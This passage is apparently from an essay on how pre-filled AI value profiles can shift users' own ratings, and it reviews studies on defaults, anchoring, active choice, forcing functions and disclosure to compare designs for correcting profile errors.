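Strandberg and colleagues think people work out their opinions partly from what they appear to have said before. Minutes after the false answer, participants' own answers had shifted about half as far as the tablet had moved their mark, as if they gave equal weight to the record and their memory. This would correspond to a = 0.5 in the weighted average used earlier for anchoring.

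Participants were more likely to correct a false answer if their original answer had been extreme and confident, but confidence did not predict how far their views shifted afterwards. Those who scored high on a short test of analytical thinking also corrected more false answers, while those who were more politically involved did not.

The effect should be weaker for Mara. She knows that the ratings are not her own, and the participants were judging specific policies, which few people have spent years making decisions about. The researchers expect that false feedback could work on values too, but they leave this question to future studies, and they followed opinions for only a week. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a theoretical paper about how AI systems influence what people want, conclude from earlier research that making a choice changes preferences most often when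 they were weak or uncertain to begin with. The effect is therefore more likely for Mara's face rating than for her nature rating.

### Advertisements as labels

People can also adopt a description of themselves that they know came from a machine. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) studied advertisements that companies target at people based on their online behaviour. In one experiment, described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes and then all saw the same advertisement for an invented restaurant with "sophisticated" American food. The researchers told some students that the advertisement had been chosen because of their browsing, told others that it was based on details such as age and gender, and gave the rest no reason.

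Students in the browsing group were more likely to say that the advertisement implied they had sophisticated tastes in food. They were also more interested in buying a discount voucher for the restaurant. An advertisement supposedly based on age and gender did not raise interest in the voucher.

In another experiment, people who thought their browsing had led to an ad for an environmentally friendly product saw themselves as "greener". They also became more interested in donating to an environmental charity, according to *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, the researchers' own summary in The Conversation. Neither this summary nor the university's account gives the size of the differences, so the experiments are better evidence that the effect exists than that it matters much.

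The wording of Mara's note makes her case look more like the browsing group's than it is. The assistant gave nature a 2 because of what it associates with farmers, which resembles targeting by age and gender. But "inferred from your answers" implies that the rating comes from something she did. If the note read "assumed because you are a farmer", she might give the rating no more weight than the students gave to an advertisement aimed at their age group.

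The label also has to be believable. Advertisements for outdoor products did not change how people uninterested in the outdoors saw themselves. A 5 for "Be wealthy" would therefore probably not change how Mara sees herself, but the 2 for nature is more of a risk because she does spray her fields. However, the labels used in these experiments, "green" and "sophisticated", are compliments. People may be slower to accept that they care little about something, which the experiments did not test.

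### Two reasons for a smaller gap

Mara could encounter her profile's description of her without opening the profile. Suppose the assistant writes a letter to the council in her name that treats the hedges as an obstacle, and she signs it in a hurry. She is now on record as saying so. If a neighbour asks her why, she may defend that view, much like the participants who explained a false answer. This is conjecture, since no one in these experiments signed anything an AI had written for them.

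Suppose that after a year the assistant asks Mara to rate nature again on a blank form, and she enters a 4 instead of the 5 she would have given at the start. The gap between her rating and the unedited profile entry has shrunk from three points to two. A company that measured accuracy by this gap would report that its profiles had improved, although only Mara's rating had changed.

Changing the 2 to a 5 would alter the assistant's next letter, but it might not restore Mara's earlier view. To find out whether the profile had changed her view, the company would need her ratings from before she saw it and a comparison group of users whose assistants worked without a profile.

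## Review designs that get more errors corrected

Designers can try to reduce wrong entries by getting more users to open the profile, helping them notice errors, making changes easier, or keeping the assistant's guess from influencing the new rating. Researchers have tested designs of each kind in settings such as pension enrolment and medicine, but not on value profiles.

### Requiring an answer

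With an active choice, nothing is pre-selected and the user has to answer. Mara's assistant could show her 20 blank ratings and require her to fill them in before it writes a letter. She would not have to open a profile, notice a wrong entry and change it, and no pre-filled number would pull her answer towards it.

The best evidence comes from the pension plan of a large US financial company. Until November 1997, new employees had to hand in a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join. The company then switched to a telephone system, and employees who didn't call stayed out of the plan. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) compared about 2,200 people hired in early 1997 with about 2,300 hired in the same months of 1998. After three months, 69 per cent of the first group had enrolled, compared with 41 per cent of the second. The gap shrank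 to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half, which suggests that many people in the second group wanted to join but kept putting it off.

The deadline doesn't seem to have made people careless. On average, they immediately chose savings rates that the later recruits took up to 30 months to reach. Their rates also showed less unexplained variation, whereas haphazard choices should have produced more.

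The company did not assign employees to the two systems at random, and it changed other things at the same time. For example, employees in 1997 expected that if they missed the 30-day window, they would have to wait until January for another chance, which may have hurried some of them. Carroll and colleagues point out that this time pressure can't explain a gap that lasted more than a year.

Only 5 per cent of employees failed to return the pension form, although there was no penalty for not returning it. It came in a packet with other forms that the law required, and the company sent reminders. An assistant could similarly include the ratings in sign-up, which users have to complete anyway. The pension result is mostly about getting people to start, though, because the employees' alternative was to do nothing, not to read a guess and accept it.

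Active choice takes time, and some people have to answer a question they don't understand. According to Carroll and colleagues, it works best when people want different things and tend to procrastinate, while defaults are better when people know less about what suits them than whoever sets the default. Value profiles fit the first case better because users differ in what they care about, put off reviewing their profiles, and usually know more about their values than an assistant does.

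### Asking before showing the guess

The assistant could also ask Mara for her rating first and then show its own. This is meant to reduce anchoring while still letting her discover that she misread an item, as P2 did in the chatbot study.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw an anchor before the background information for an estimate, and others saw it afterwards. If we treat the true value as the participant's own view, the anchor had a weight of 0.49 when it came first and 0.32 when it came second. With either weight, Mara would enter a 4 instead of a 5 after rounding. The paper's effect size doesn't match its averages and standard deviations, so the exact weights may be unreliable.

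Unlike those participants, the pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave their own estimate before they saw the AI's. Their final estimate was, on average, 51 per cent of the way from their first one to the AI's. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether it was better or worse than their own.

Mara has less reason than the experts did to think the AI might know something she doesn't. But P6 gave way to the AI's guess on national security even though his own rating of 5 was still on the screen. The assistant could protect Mara's first answer by saving it as her rating before showing her the AI's guess. If the two differed by at least two points, it could then ask whether she had understood the item, without suggesting a new number. No study has tested this version.

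*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment in which people predicted a risk. Some saw the AI's recommendation with the question, while others saw it only after making their own prediction, which they then revised. The reanalysis suggests that answering first can improve how people use AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell when the AI's prediction is better than their own. Mara could likewise have trouble recognising the occasional item that the assistant gets right.

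Asking Mara for her answers before showing her the assistant's guesses takes at least as long as filling in a blank form. The guesses then serve as a check on her answers but no longer save her any work.

### Prompts that force reflection

Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, let users see the guess but try to stop them from accepting it too quickly. They mainly act on the noticing step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt routine decisions.

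In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants immediately saw each suggestion with an explanation, and some of them also saw the AI's confidence. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

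When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, 64 per cent of people followed it if they saw the suggestion immediately, compared with 48 per cent under the three forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. But people who worked without AI chose correctly on the same questions 49 per cent of the time, so the designs recovered only part of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ reliably, so answering first had no clear advantage over waiting or clicking.

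Participants rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), though not as more difficult. The AI still helped them overall, because they weren't very good at the task alone. Across all questions, they identified the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with a forcing design and 42 per cent without AI. For Mara, by contrast, the AI's guess can save time but can't make her rating more accurate, except where she misreads an item.

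Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes a study in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with the help of AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the recommendations, and they were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Asking people to write down reasons for each option may weaken default effects more than giving them extra time. In *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), Steffel, Williams and Pogacar asked people to imagine renting a flat with 14 possible upgrades. One group started with all the upgrades and could remove them, while the other started with none and could add them. The first group ended up with 4.39 more upgrades. When participants first wrote a short note on why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each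 item, the gap fell to 2.38. In a follow-up, making people wait at least 60 seconds had no effect on the gap.

Some participants may have quit because they had to write notes. The paper's statistics imply that about 280 participants were in the groups that wrote notes and about 400 in the groups that didn't. If the groups started out the same size, many note-writers quit, and those who stayed may have been unusually careful. But in another experiment everyone wrote notes, either before or after choosing, and the two groups were about the same size. Writing notes first still reduced the gap from 3.49 upgrades to 1.97, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

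Mara would probably not write 20 notes before getting a letter about a drain. The assistant could ask for notes only on entries likely to affect what it writes, but it would need a way to identify those entries. Too much friction can also increase mental effort and reduce performance and trust, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

### Telling people about the default

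A warning such as "We filled this in for you, and that may influence your answer" takes only a few seconds to read. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested whether such a warning reduces default effects. Alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the New York Times filled in an imaginary advance directive with either comfort or longer life already selected. Some learned about the defaults beforehand and others afterwards. Both groups also learned that other participants had received the opposite default, so nobody had reason to take it as a recommendation. Everyone then completed the form again with nothing selected.

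The table shows the average share choosing comfort across five specific treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

| When people answered | Comfort default | Longer-life default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing about the defaults | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| After hearing about them | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| On a blank form, having heard only after their first answers | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |
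| On a blank form, having heard before their first answers | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8 points |

Disclosure may have reduced the effect of the defaults, but it didn't remove it. The defaults had no clear influence on the overall goal of care, and more than three-quarters of each group chose comfort. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that these highly educated participants had firm views about their overall goal.

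Steffel and colleagues found even less benefit from disclosing the default. Across four of their experiments, the default effect was about as large with disclosure (d = 1.29) as without it (d = 1.16). In another experiment, they offered people free hot chocolate and put up a sign explaining the default and its purpose. Ninety per cent took whipped cream when it came by default, compared with 2 per cent when they had to ask for it.

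According to the researchers, people who know about a default still don't know how to counteract it. They continue to think mainly of reasons to keep it, as query theory predicts. The notes about the flat gave people reasons for the alternative, which a warning doesn't do.

In one experiment, disclosure also made people consider the defaults fairer. A label such as "This is only a guess" could therefore improve Mara's opinion of the assistant without leading her to correct more of its guesses.

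Getting people to open their profiles might do more to correct errors. In a conference poster, Chew (2023) reports that people were more interested in learning how to record their wishes about medical care when they heard that a default conflicted with those wishes. This evidence is thin, and interest may not lead to action. But an assistant could name one of its guesses in the notification. "We assumed that caring for nature isn't a priority for you" gives Mara a better reason to open her profile than "Your profile is ready".

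### Changing what the screen asks

Four further designs change the entries themselves. The table shows how far each has support from experiments on other subjects.

| Design | Step it acts on | Support | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed statements instead of "Is this right?" | Noticing | Related experiments | More to read |
| Specific wording | Noticing | Argument alone | Several statements per value |
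| Links to the user's own words | Noticing | Mixed results from other tasks | Time to read the source |
| Blanks where evidence is thin | All steps, for those entries | Argument, plus the evidence for active choice | One question per blank |

With opposed statements, Mara would choose between "I would keep a hedge even if it slowed the harvest" and "I would take out a hedge to speed up the harvest", with neither selected in advance. She can't simply say yes, so acquiescence has no obvious way to bias her answer. The notes about the flat helped for a similar reason, by making people consider both options, and the two-sided question in Clifford and Sullivan's study of conspiracy beliefs also did better than a single statement. A hurried user could still tap whichever statement came first, so the assistant should vary the order. Mara's choice would also show only which side she is on, not whether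 her score should be 4 or 6.

The two hedge statements are also specific, so Mara can check them against what she has done. The case for specific wording is still only an argument, with no empirical evidence to support it.

A short quotation from the user beside each rating would be quicker to check than a link to the chat it came from. Participants in the study of ChatGPT histories did use links to their own words to find mistakes, but *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. Mara can rate an item in a few seconds. Opening an old chat and working out what she meant would take longer, so for most ratings she might as well answer the question herself. For the 2 on nature, the assistant would have nothing relevant to quote, and "No source" would be a useful warning.

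The assistant could go further and leave an entry blank when it had nothing to quote. Sun and colleagues found that models are poor at judging how well supported their own claims are, so a simple rule like this may be safer than asking the model how confident it is. But the assistant could still quote Mara's remark about running a farm as evidence that she doesn't care about nature, so a person or a second model would have to check that the quotation supports the rating.

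All of these designs work better if users can make changes easily. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021), a review of 61 studies, describes an experiment in which 59 per cent of people kept a pre-selected donation when they had to solve small puzzles to change it, compared with 34 per cent when they didn't have to. Mara should therefore be able to change a rating with a tap, without having to persuade a chatbot.

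### Asking again after some months

A user who skipped her profile at sign-up, or accepted it too quickly, could get another chance to review it later. The assistant might show Mara five blank items every three months, which would cover all 20 within a year. If a new rating differed from the stored one by two points or more, the assistant could ask her which was right. She wouldn't have to find the profile or notice an error, and each round would take less than a minute.

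Loewenstein's participants answered again on a blank form almost immediately, and the original default still had an effect of 11 points. Waiting a few months would give Mara time to forget the number she had seen, but she would have spent those months reading letters based on it. Lemken mentions studies in which a default continued to influence people after it was removed, so the case for waiting months is supported only by argument.

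If Mara has rated an item before, the assistant should keep the old rating and its date, because the assistant's letters may have changed her view since then.

### What pre-filling does well

Blank forms work only if people fill them in. Many patients in the advance-directive trials never returned a valid form, and the note-writers missing from the flat experiment may have grown tired of writing. Most of Schwartz's respondents finish his questionnaire, but they came to answer questions. Mara came to write a letter, so she may be less willing to fill in a blank form.

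If the profile is blank, the assistant still has to decide whether a letter about widening a gate should mention the hedge, and it will fall back on whatever the model tends to write. Even the pension company with the compulsory form had a fallback, since it treated the few employees who didn't return the form as having declined.

A personalised default can also suit people better than one default for everyone. Lemken describes a retirement savings experiment in which 60 per cent of participants accepted an investment option matched to their age, compared with 42 per cent when everyone was given the same balanced option. Many who accepted the age-matched option may have avoided a difficult decision and ended up with a sensible investment.

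High acceptance can also mean that people stopped considering the alternatives. In a similar experiment, 12.1 per cent chose a socially responsible fund when nothing was pre-selected. When a different kind of fund was pre-selected, this fell to 6.5 per cent if everyone had the same default and 4.4 per cent if the default was based on age. The age-based default had the larger effect even though age is a poor guide to whether someone wants a socially responsible fund.

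Carroll and colleagues warn that defaults based on visible characteristics may help little when people differ in ways the person setting the default cannot observe. Mara's hedges are one such difference. An assistant would have a much better case for pre-filling ratings she herself entered on an earlier questionnaire, as long as it showed her how old they were.

### Two designs for Mara's profile

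Suppose the assistant replaces Mara's optional review with one of two designs. The first leaves all 20 entries blank for her to rate. The second leaves ten blank and fills in the other ten, which she can change on the same screen.

The figures in this example are invented, like those in the earlier formula for surviving errors. Assume that 80 per cent of users like Mara finish 20 questions and 90 per cent finish ten, and that anyone who quits keeps the original profile with its eight errors. Answers on a blank form count as correct. Users who finish the ten questions also see the pre-filled entries and correct 42 per cent of the errors there, the rate used earlier for people who open their profiles.

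| Design | Questions asked | Users who open or finish | Errors left for those users | Average errors left for all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional review | 0 | 50% | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Ten blanks chosen at random | 10 | 90% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Ten blanks covering six of the eight errors | 10 | 90% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| All 20 blank | 20 | 80% | 0 | 1.6 |

Ten well-chosen questions remove almost as many errors on average as 20. If fewer than 77 per cent of users finished the longer form, the ten questions would remove more errors. But this depends on the assistant correctly identifying where it has little evidence. If it chose the blanks at random, the longer form would remove more errors as long as at least 64 per cent of users finished it.

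A typical user has only two wrong entries, so she gains much less. Answering the same 20 questions would reduce her average number of errors from 1.6 to 0.4. The assistant can't let her skip the form, because it doesn't know in advance which users are typical.

The assistant could, however, limit the harm from quitting early by saving each answer immediately and starting with the entries for which it has the least evidence. If Mara rated nature in the third question and quit after the sixth, her 5 would already be in the profile when the assistant wrote to the council.
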